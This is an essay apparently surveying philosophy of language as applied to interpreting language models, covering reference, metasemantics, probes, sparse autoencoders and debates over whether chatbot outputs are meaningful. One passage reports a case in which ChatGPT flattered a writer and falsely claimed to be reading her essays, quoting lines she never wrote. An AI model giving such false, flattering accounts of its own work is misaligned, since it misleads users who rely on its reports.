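# Philosophy of language for interpreting artificial systems: what carries over and what fails

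## What has to be interpreted, and what a theory of meaning offers

Philosophy of language is the study of how words and sentences come to have meaning and how listeners work out what a speaker means by them. For most of the past century, its examples were human speakers. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new kind of case because they produce fluent text on almost any subject, although nobody programmed the meanings of words into them. Researchers who study these systems want to know what the text means, what the numbers inside the network stand for, and whether the system believes anything.

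Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Spain?" and the model outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Any reader understands the answer, but it is much harder to say why "Madrid" in that output should refer to the city at all, whether some state of the network stands for Madrid, or whether the model believes what a person giving the same answer would normally believe.

### From text to activations and back

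A language model does not operate on words directly. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers, and at this first stage the list for "capital" is the same whether the text is about Spain or about investment. Then comes a stack of layers. In every layer a mechanism called attention adds to each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with more weight on the tokens that matter in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the numbers at "it" come to carry information about the class. A second component, the MLP, transforms each position on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods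 for studying networks from within, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after attention adds its output. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation.

The network uses the activation at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In the Spanish example, "Madrid" is the first word of the answer, so the activations must already favour Madrid over every other city before the model outputs anything. This is a good reason to look at activations as well as text.

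Training sets the network's weights, which determine how it transforms these numbers. Developers first adjust the weights to make the network better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. Some critics infer from the first stage that predicting tokens is all such a model does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, since the objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does. They are equally wary of inferring too much from correct answers, which a model can produce by exploiting shallow regularities. For example, "Madrid" appears so often near "capital of Spain" that giving the correct answer is weak evidence of any further ability.

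### Output, internal states and the system as a whole

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The bank can explain that the 550 means she is a poor credit risk. Lucie then asks what a number in the middle of the network, 13,483, means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, since only the network as a whole yields an assessment. The bank may be wrong about this, but its position is coherent, so interpreting the output does not automatically provide an interpretation of the states that produced it.

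Someone interpreting the text of the Spanish answer wants to know what "Madrid" refers to and what the sentence claims, if anything. (The same six words could be a line in a play that the user asked for.) Someone interpreting internal states picks an activation, such as the one at the end of the question, and asks what it or some pattern within it stands for. Interpreters who treat such a pattern as one unit call it a feature or a direction, and they often label it with a concept. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers use "feature" both for the pattern in the network and for the thing in the world, so that "the Spain feature" might be a direction among activations or a country. Philosophers distinguish the two as vehicle and content. A researcher's label for a direction is a hypothesis about its content.

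If an artificial system has beliefs, they belong to the system as a whole. Labels on its features are not enough to determine what it believes. A network whose features for Madrid, Spain and capitals are all active might be representing that Madrid is the capital of Spain, denying it, or merely supposing it. Trying to find out which is part of what Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls propositional interpretability.

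The answers at these levels can differ within a single exchange. Suppose a user asks for a quiz with deliberately wrong answers and the model outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain". The sentence is false, but the activations might still carry the information that the right answer is Madrid, and few people would say the model believes that Barcelona is the capital.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

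A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information off activations. The researcher runs many sentences with a known property through the model, records the activations at one layer, fits the classifier (often plain logistic regression) to predict the property, and tests it on sentences not used in the fitting. In the running example, the property might be which country the question is about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models as people, cites work in which Gurnee and Tegmark found linear representations of space and time in the Llama-2 models, so a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation can estimate where a place lies. But a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information.

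To find that out, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change an activation and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Lasri and colleagues, whose experiment Millière and Buckner cite, erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had evidently been using that information. In the Spanish example, researchers would replace whatever in the activation seems to stand for Spain with its French equivalent and see whether the model now outputs "Paris". Barez and colleagues recommend checking a feature for necessity (removing it removes the concept from the responses), sufficiency (activating it alone brings the concept in) and specificity (activating it does not bring in other concepts). Even then, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, for instance,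 may not be the only structure that encodes refusal, and may not capture all of it.

Probes require a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a learned dictionary of features. The motive is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because a network packs in more features than it has dimensions. The dictionary $D$ therefore has more entries than the activation $h$ has numbers, and the autoencoder looks for a list of coefficients $z$, nearly all of them zero, such that $h \approx Dz$. In the standard version, training minimises

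$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Researchers then read through the texts that activate an item and give it a label.

The features in a dictionary are less stable than their labels suggest. A larger dictionary may split one feature for "bank" into separate ones for investment banks and river banks. A general feature can also miss cases it should cover. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a feature for that word has absorbed part of the general feature's direction. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train two autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur, although broader clusters recur more consistently.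 So a feature labelled "Spain" is a candidate vehicle found by one run of one method, and another run may not find it.

### Reference, content and sense

Reference is the relation between a word or state and the thing in the world that it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) introduces reference through its effect on whether a sentence is true. To adapt its example about American presidents, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true and "Seville is the capital of Spain" is false. The sentences differ only in the name, so the name must contribute whatever makes one true and the other false, and the obvious candidate is the city.

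Meaning must involve more than reference. "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" refer to the same city, yet "Madrid is Madrid" is trivial, while "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is something people have to learn. The two sentences differ in content, or what they convey about the world. Philosophers call the content of a whole sentence a proposition. The logician Gottlob Frege explained such differences by appeal to sense, the way an expression presents the thing it refers to. He compared this to observing the Moon through a telescope. The Moon is the referent, and the image inside the telescope is the sense, which is one-sided but available to anyone who looks. The image on the observer's retina is a private idea. Millians deny that names have senses and hold that a name's content is simply the object it stands for. They must then explain why "Clark Kent is Superman" seems so much more informative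 than "Clark Kent is Clark Kent".

Anyone interpreting a network faces the same distinction. A direction that is active for both "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" might stand for the city, while one active only for the longer phrase might stand for the city under that description, or for the status of being a capital. A probe that only sorts true sentences from false ones can't distinguish these possibilities, because swapping two expressions with the same referent does not change whether a simple sentence is true.

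### What a word means, and what makes it mean that

A semantic theory assigns meanings to expressions. A metasemantic theory gives the facts that make those assignments correct. The philosopher David Kaplan illustrated the difference with Pig Latin. It is a semantic fact that "ohsnay" means snow, but the reason it means snow is a historical or sociological fact. Lucie's question is also metasemantic. She knows that 550 is supposed to be an assessment of her creditworthiness and wants to know what makes it one. The bank explains that programmers trained SmartCredit to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. It has to cite this history because the same starting network, trained on other data, might have ended up assessing people's political affiliation or favourite films. The bank's explanation is a form of externalism, on which meaning depends partly on facts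 outside the speaker.

Several families of metasemantic theory offer competing explanations of why "Madrid" in the model's answer means Madrid, if it does. On causal-historical theories, the word refers to the city because a chain of uses leads back to the occasion when people named the city. Intention-based theories, which descend from Paul Grice, start from the speaker's intentions. A speaker means that Madrid is the capital by intending the audience to believe it, intending them to recognise this intention, and intending that recognition to be their reason for believing it.

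Informational theories, on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it, fit activations more naturally than they fit words. But on these theories a state can never be wrong. If both flies and bees set off a certain neural state in a frog, that state is an accurate sign of flies-or-bees. Functional theories avoid this problem by holding that a state represents what it is *supposed* to respond to, as determined by a history of selection, through either evolution or training.

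Role-based theories hold that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to other expressions, so "Madrid" means what it does because of how it relates to words like "Spain", "capital" and "Barcelona". A result in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) gives this view some intuitive support. The paper describes word vectors that a system learned only by predicting nearby words. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a result whose nearest word vector is "Paris". Finally, interpretationist theories, such as Donald Davidson's, hold that a speaker's words and beliefs have whatever contents the best overall interpretation gives them, where a good interpretation makes the speaker mostly right.

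The choice among these families changes what a given piece of evidence shows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that the "stochastic parrot" argument, the charge that language models string words together without meaning, works only if meaning requires reference to the outside world and a speaker's intentions. If meaning consists in relations among words, a model that has learned those relations is not missing anything. But Millière and Buckner think it unclear whether the statistical correlations between tokens that a model learns amount to the inferential roles that role-based theorists had in mind.

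### Two standards for a borrowed theory

An interpreter who borrows one of these theories should be able to check whether a machine meets its conditions. For informational theories, a probe can test whether an activation carries the information. Functional theories require a history of selection, and the developer of a trained network may have far better records of that history than biologists have for the frog. Grice's conditions are hard to check, because an interpreter would first have to know which states of a network are intentions before testing whether the model intended its user to recognise one.

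When a machine fails such a check, the condition may be at fault. Cappelen and Dever argue that existing externalist accounts of content are anthropocentric, and they propose to remove the specifically human parts and keep the rest. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they consider the more drastic possibility that AI systems have alien contents and need a fundamentally different kind of metasemantics from the human one. Both proposals are reasonable, but they risk letting any machine pass, because an interpreter could delete every condition it fails. Each deletion therefore needs its own justification.

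A theory should also separate right interpretations from wrong ones. Causal theories struggle to do this because of the qua problem. If people introduced the word "water" in front of a pool of H2O, a causal theory has to explain why the word refers to that substance rather than to liquid in general or to colourless liquid. The same difficulty arises for "Madrid" in a training corpus, where the word appears in reports about a city, a football club and the Spanish government. On Davidson's approach, many interpretations may make a speaker's sentences come out equally true, and W. V. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation denies that there must be a fact about which of them is right. A neat mapping between activations and the world does not identify the right interpretation either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that models with different architectures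 might share a similar geometry without being sensitive to the same property of the input. An estimate of Madrid's position, read off Llama-2, could come from a state that stands for the location or from one that tracks which words tend to appear near "Madrid" in text.

There is often a tradeoff between how easily a condition on meaning can be checked and how precisely it identifies what a state is about. Informational conditions are easy to check largely because they are weak. A state that carries information about Madrid will usually also carry information about Spain, capitals and the word "Madrid". An intention to talk about the city would pick out only the city, but there is no agreed way to find such an intention in a network.

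## Deciding whether a model's words refer to anything

A language model trained only on text has had no direct contact with Madrid, which raises the question of how its word "Madrid" could refer to the city. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone cannot teach a system what words mean. Their example, which Koch retells in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, is a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It learns to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but it has never been on land and can't connect anything it hears about coconuts to an actual coconut, so Bender and Koller deny that it knows what the word means. They think a language model is in the same position because all it has to go on is how words are distributed in text.

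This argument is about what the octopus knows. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful language. The two questions might have different answers, because people regularly talk about things they know almost nothing about. Someone hearing the word "quark" for the first time can ask what a quark is, and that question is about quarks.

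### Names, kinds and experts

On a view often credited to Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it. If language models have no knowledge or beliefs, the names they use would not refer to anything on this view. Saul Kripke argued against the view in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, and Mandelkern and Linzen adapt one of his examples. Luke is taking a logic class. The only thing he has read about the mathematician Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which is false because Gödel proved it. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. His message is false because it is about Peano. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true.

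In Kripke's account, someone introduces a name by pointing at a thing or describing it, and other people pick the name up and pass it on. Richard Feynman's parents name their baby and talk about him to friends, the friends talk to others, and eventually the name reaches a stranger who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist. The stranger could hardly tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, but still refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him. Kripke adds that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person it came from, so someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not continuing the chain. Kripke thinks words for natural kinds work in much the same way. People call some samples "gold", and the word then covers whatever is the same substance as nearly all of them.

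Hilary Putnam reached similar conclusions. He imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew the chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also described a division of linguistic labour. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, because the speaker's word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Such a speaker would do no better than the octopus at connecting the word to the right objects.

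### Following a word into the training data

An interpreter can turn these theories into a procedure. To interpret "Peano" in a model's output, she starts with the occasion on which people began to call this man Peano, then follows the name through colleagues, journals and textbooks into the model's training text. Both steps are easy for a well-known name, and the details rarely matter. (A name like "Madrid" may have no single naming ceremony behind it, but Mandelkern and Linzen treat the ceremony as an idealisation.) Every link so far is human, so she must then ask whether the model's "Peano" continues the chain after training or merely looks like a word that does.

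Suppose Luke texts "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", and ants at a picnic happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the same sentence. Luke has claimed something about Peano, and the ants have not. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model that outputs this sentence, after training on the same text Luke has read, is more like Luke or the ants. The usual argument that it is like the ants is that a model receives only strings of symbols, and strings don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in a corpus have histories, which fix what they refer to even for a user who has no access to those histories. Luke, for example, refers to Peano even though he wrongly thinks the name's history leads back to whoever proved incompleteness.

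Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that the chain reaches the model's output. They think this depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community that uses the name. The model's conversation looks ordinary, which is some evidence that it does. But membership may require an intention to use words as the community does, even if it is only implicit, like a small child's. They leave open whether models can have such an intention.

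### Whether training can replace an intention

Koch tries to show that a model can refer without intentions, even assuming that it has no mental states at all. He distinguishes learning a name from using it later. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so requiring a fresh intention to conform to earlier use each time would be too strict. The speaker only has to lack an intention to deviate, which is trivially true of a system without intentions. When someone first learns a name, however, something has to secure continuity with earlier use. In humans, it is an intention to refer to the same person as others do, whoever that is. Koch argues that training secures this continuity in a language model, since developers build the model to apply words as its training texts apply them. Kripke wanted his condition to exclude cases like the aardvark, and training a model to predict human text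 excludes them too. If this works for names, it also works for "water", "tiger", "money" and other words that people could introduce by pointing at samples.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects to Koch's claim that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models build vectors from statistics, which is not obviously how people learn words. Some of the texts also record people apologising or describing a red beach ball in front of them, whereas a model can't see the ball and may be unable to apologise. These points are true, but Koch's argument only requires the *referent* to stay the same. For example, Luke and a historian of mathematics both refer to Peano, even though they use "Peano" very differently.

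Green offers an alternative based on J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, in which a speaker utters words with sensitivity to their grammar, whether or not the speaker knows what they mean. Someone who doesn't know Swahili can say "Mbwa anabweka", aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and the sentence will still mean that the dog barks. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words keep their standard meanings too. This covers words such as "every" and "not", for which a naming ceremony makes little sense. But grammar can't explain why a word has one referent rather than another. A model trained on Twin Earth's text would be just as sensitive to grammar, but its "water" would refer to XYZ. Green's account works only if the words already belong to a particular community's language, and an interpreter still needs the words' history to establish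 that.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a condition that is easier to check. In their first example, a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make a copy. The name has derivative reference, which means that it inherits its reference from the original page. If a program picks single words at random from a corpus, those words also have derivative reference. But if its output happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident, like one formed by wind in sand.

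To count as meaningful, a new sentence therefore needs a further causal connection to the training data. Being grammatical is not enough, since swapping words of the same category can yield "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. A system passes their two-part test if it reliably produces intelligible text when its training data are intelligible, and if it would produce gibberish had developers trained it on gibberish. Language models pass both parts, and the random-word program fails the first. Lederman and Mahowald call the test rough and consider passing it neither necessary nor sufficient for the causal sensitivity they have in mind. Still, anyone can apply it without deciding whether a model has intentions or belongs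 to a community, so it is the most usable test so far of whether training preserves the link.

### Reference from the designers' intentions

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that a model's names can refer but denies that training connects them to Kripke's chains. It compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. The person counting can ignore the fact that Kant was expressing propositions, and a model likewise uses people's posts only as data about word sequences. Reference comes from the designers, who built the system to produce true and relevant sentences. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees states a truth in this sense without having intentions. When a bank's computer sends "Message for SAMUEL" to an address shared by a father and son of that name, the word refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. But an exact duplicate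 of a language model that came into existence by accident would not state truths.

The counting analogy overlooks an important difference between a count, which produces a number, and a model, which outputs "Peano" again because people wrote "Peano" about Peano. The article's evidence about training is also weak, since it relies partly on asking ChatGPT how it works. One of the answers the article reprints is that such explanations come from public documents, not introspection.

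Appealing to the designers' intentions raises a further difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams building the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text were meaningful. Designers have also never heard of most of the people their model can name. A general intention that the outputs be true doesn't pick out Peano unless something else already connects "Peano" to him, and the training text is the only candidate. So the designers' intentions might explain why an output counts as a statement, but not whom it is about.

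The article suggests that ChatGPT treats names roughly as descriptions, which would change how people should read a model's errors. If that were right, and a model's only information about Peano were Luke's one sentence, its "Peano" would refer to Gödel and its seemingly false statement would be true. Anyone who wants to count that statement as an error about Peano therefore has a reason to prefer the causal account.

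### SmartCredit and "high risk"

In the cases so far, the system learned its words from people who already used them. SmartCredit, the network whose score kept Lucie from getting a mortgage, did not learn its outputs that way. Cappelen and Dever treat its output as the statement that Lucie is high risk, and ask what connects that output to the property of being high risk. Kripke's theory does not apply as it stands, because SmartCredit never pointed at high risk or picked it out by a description, and it has no intention to use a term as its programmers do.

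Cappelen and Dever respond by abstracting from the human details. They assume that SmartCredit does detect high risk, and look in its history for something that plays the part that naming plays for humans. They find it in the training that the bank described to Lucie, in which programmers label each old case "high risk" or "low risk" and a scoring function rewards outputs that match the label. Their proposal, AI Anchoring, is that the outputs express high risk because of this reward. They avoid abstracting much further, since a theory that required only *some* relation to the environment would be empty.

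The method assumes that SmartCredit detects high risk, so it can explain why the output has that content but gives no reason to believe the output has any content at all. It also allows more than one answer about what the content is. Suppose a programmer, Pat, mislabels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. The property that all the "high risk" cases share is then being high risk *or being A, B or C*. An interpreter can avoid this odd result by appealing to what Pat meant by the label, but then the content depends on a human intention. If Pat also invents some cases to enlarge the training set, there is no fact about whether those people would have repaid their loans, and the network may have learned to detect people whom Pat would consider high risk.

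The scoring function matters too. SmartCredit outputs a probability $L$ that a person is high risk. Let $A$ be 1 if the label is "high risk" and 0 if it is "low risk". Two common penalties for a single case are

$$\text{Brier} = (L-A)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\big[A\log L + (1-A)\log(1-L)\big]$$

For someone with the label "high risk", lowering $L$ from 0.01 to 0.001 increases the Brier penalty by less than 2 per cent and the log loss by 50 per cent. Suppose SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. An interpreter might decide that its output stands for the simplest property on which its penalty is reliably low. That property could be high risk if the interpreter uses the Brier penalty, but being high risk or a bitcoin speculator (or both) if the interpreter uses log loss. Kripke's theory gives no reason to prefer either measure, and Cappelen and Dever choose by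 asking which reading would give the system's users more knowledge.

Cappelen and Dever use a different causal theory for the reference to Lucie herself, whose name plays little part in the network. SmartCredit receives a lot of data about her income, payments and online activity. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, and Cappelen and Dever apply this idea to the data. If a few of the records belong to someone else, the verdict is still about Lucie, but it rests partly on misinformation.

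### Invented citations

Language models sometimes output citations of articles that do not exist. Suppose one combines a real philosopher, a real journal and a made-up title. An interpreter can trace the names to the philosopher and the journal, so the citation makes a false claim about a real person. The title can't be traced to any article and names nothing, although its words have their usual meanings. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's treatment of factual errors, on which "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is false but perfectly intelligible.

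An invented author is harder to deal with, because a model may combine a common first name with a common surname, and there will often be somebody with that full name. On a causal theory, the output refers to this person only if a chain of uses leads from them to it, so finding someone with the name doesn't establish reference. Searching the training data would help if the name never occurred there. If it did occur, the interpreter would still have to find out whether those occurrences influenced this output or whether the model assembled the name from parts.

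### Names that a model coins

Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. The answer described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. If the name is new, as the task requires, no earlier text uses it for him, so there is no chain of earlier uses for the model to continue. They also describe a task in which the things named are new too, because the model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and discusses them under those names.

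This is a problem for what Lederman and Mahowald call bibliotechnism, the view that models, like libraries or printing presses, only transmit meaning that humans have already produced. Its defenders could look for a human intention elsewhere. The people who rated the model's answers during training had intentions, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model trained without such ratings could coin names too. The user who wrote the prompt also had intentions, but if a random process had generated the same prompt, the answer would seem to be just as much about Robespierre.

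That leaves the reader as the source of meaning, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the best option for bibliotechnists. A theory on which readers make text meaningful has to avoid implying that sentences formed by the wind have meaning. Cappelen and Dever's appeal to knowledge avoids this, because nobody learns anything from such sentences. But it still seems to imply that a frog's croak has linguistic meaning if it sounds something like "rain" and the frog makes it only on nights before rain.

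Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, since a model with intentions could introduce names as people do. Koch mentions a less demanding possibility, that a model could introduce a name through a description whose words already refer. This might work for the parts of a picture, but it works less well for Marion Starlight, because Louis Antoine de Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine on the same day as Robespierre. If the name refers to only one of them, that is probably because of what happened inside the model when it produced the name.

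### Words whose use shifts

Developers often train an existing model further on new material, which can abruptly change how it uses a word. Kripke's theory deals well with such changes. Suppose a company trains a model on internal documents in which "Madrid" is the code name of a product. The company has started a new chain of use, like someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" in Kripke's example. The model's "Madrid" refers to the product when its use descends from those documents. Koch can accept this, because he grants that developers could train a system to depart from ordinary usage.

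Reference is harder to determine when a model changes gradually. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after its initial training as it processes new cases, until it disagrees with many of the original labels. It might have become better at detecting cancer than the people who labelled the cases, found a category that makes more medical sense than "cancer" does, or started tracking a random collection of features of the blood. A causal chain leads back to the original labels in all three situations, so the interpreter can't tell from the existence of a chain whether the output is still about cancer.

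Evans's theory allows for shifts like this. In his example, a youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first their "Turnip" still refers to the youth, but as they learn more about the newcomer, he becomes the dominant source of their information and the name comes to refer to him. Evans thought dominance depended on more than the amount of information, and Cappelen and Dever think it depends partly on what interpreters care about. They find it plausible that many questions about drifting systems have no answer until the systems' users settle on one. A hospital would learn more from a report on how the detector now sorts cases than from a ruling on whether its word still means cancer.

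### From the word to the state behind it

The causal theory gives a definite result in ordinary cases. When a model outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", "Barcelona" refers to Barcelona, and the sentence is false for the same reason it would be in a newspaper. This result is about the words, and it doesn't settle whether the model itself was referring to the city, in the sense of intending to talk about it. Koch sets that question aside, as do Mandelkern and Linzen.

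Interpreters also need context, because a word's history can leave its reference ambiguous. Green notes that training data contain the name "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Onassis, so the model's "Aristotle" is ambiguous, and sometimes there may be no fact about which of them it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the activation vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. An interpreter could use such clusters to work out whether "kiwi" in a given output means the bird or the fruit.

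But she can't use the history of the word to work out what the activation itself stands for. People passed "Madrid" from speaker to speaker and into the corpus, but nobody named anything with the numbers at layer 20 or passed them on. The printed name would have the same history whatever those numbers carried information about. AI Anchoring does not help either, and Cappelen and Dever set internal states aside when they introduce it. Programmers labelled SmartCredit's cases as high or low risk, but they did not label the 13,483 in the middle of the network that Lucie asked about. Training shaped that number only through its effect on the final score.

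## Deciding what a given output says

Suppose a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window". The sentence could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the history of the word "bat" can't settle which, because each meaning has its own history. Other words have a single settled meaning but contribute something different in different contexts. "She" can refer to any woman or girl, and what counts as "tall" depends on whether the conversation is about toddlers or basketball players. With a human speaker, people usually settle such questions by working out what the speaker had in mind, but it is much less clear what could settle them for a chatbot.

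### What the words mean and what the speaker means

Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by uttering it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give an example in which the two differ by accident. A doctor wants Mary, in Room 9, to have her medication at six. His watch shows four, so he points at the room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The doctor meant that Mary should have her medication at six, but he said that Jane should have hers at seven. A nurse who gives it to Jane at seven can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

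Grice thought that speaker's meaning was more basic than the meaning of words and sentences, which he hoped to explain through the intentions of the people who use them. If he was right, a system without intentions could hardly produce meaningful sentences. Many people would readily deny that a chatbot means anything *by* its output, but it is a bigger step to deny that the output means anything.

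### An argument that outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that these outputs have no literal meaning, because an output has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and language models can't have those intentions.

They support the first premise with cases about a speaker called Sita. She says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she has mistaken a piece of sports equipment for the animal. Everyone else can see what the object is, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her "bat" meant the animal even though the situation favoured the other reading, apparently because she intended it to.

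Other words raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" is probably Maya, unless Sita needs her red glasses to see that far. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true only if he is being compared with children his age. In "There is something in the boot", "boot" means footwear in Canada but may mean the trunk of a car in Britain.

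Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the last case to extend the argument to every word. The same marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply, and they think it is the speaker's intention. Speakers still can't use words however they like. Sita can't talk about the back of a car by saying "boot" in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect anyone there to understand. The intention can be implicit rather than a conscious decision. Sita implicitly intends the animal sense of "bat" if a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say the word.

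They support the second premise by describing how models process text. Tokens are often fragments of words, so a model doesn't work with units of meaning. The letters of "bat" receive the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model has would be about which tokens go together. When someone asks Sita the way to New York University, she remembers a subway line and reports it, whereas a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

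On this view, readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot outputs that a bat can, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading answers the question, even though there is no fact about what the word meant.

### Why calling an output false presupposes a meaning

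In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies praised her work lavishly. When she asked whether it was really reading the essays, it output "I am actually reading them—every word" and mentioned lines about Madonna and Instagram that had supposedly stuck with it. Guinzburg had written no such lines, and according to Stone and Stojnić, ChatGPT had not retrieved any of her texts.

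Almost anyone would call that output false. It can be false only if it says that something is the case, which requires "reading" to mean reading and "them" to refer to Guinzburg's essays. A meaningless string could be misleading but not false. People who accuse a chatbot of inventing a quotation likewise assume that its words could have matched a real one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the *ersatz* meaning is false, and that this is enough to explain how the output misled people. Stone and Stojnić accept that critics could talk this way but find it cumbersome. They also worry that the same reasoning would make the doctor's instruction to the nurse an illusion of meaning, since he had no intention that matched what he said. The Guinzburg case shows how much ordinary criticism of chatbots Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to rephrase, though it doesn't refute them.

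### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as one over which of three claims to reject, since they can't all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, meaningful output requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in their recent work, hold that chatbots do have communicative intentions, and treat ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful output requires such intentions, drawing mostly on human speech.

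Psycholinguists think that when a speaker wants to mention a dog, the concept activates the word "dog" and, more weakly, related words such as "cat" and "bone". The most active word is selected, and later stages turn it into sounds. Speakers don't consciously control this process, and it sometimes goes wrong. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false, even though they didn't intend to say "rats". Stone and Stojnić conclude that speakers produce whichever word their language system selects, and that this word keeps its conventional meaning whatever the speaker intended.

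Their account has the same result for Sita as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, because her language system selected the word for the animal. The two accounts differ on slips of the tongue. The thought that explains the contestant's utterance is about cats, so the intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require for "rats" seems to be missing. They would have to call the sentence meaningless or find a further implicit intention behind it, and neither option is attractive. Slips are therefore good evidence against their first premise.

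A model can select words too, according to Stone and Stojnić. Early in training, its vectors for different occurrences of "racket" differ only randomly. Training then pushes the vectors for occurrences near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction and those for occurrences near "din" and "banging" in another, because this improves the model's predictions of nearby words. Each group traces back to a different English word with its own history. The model need not follow the conventions of English deliberately, just as a chess program makes legal moves without intending to obey the rules.

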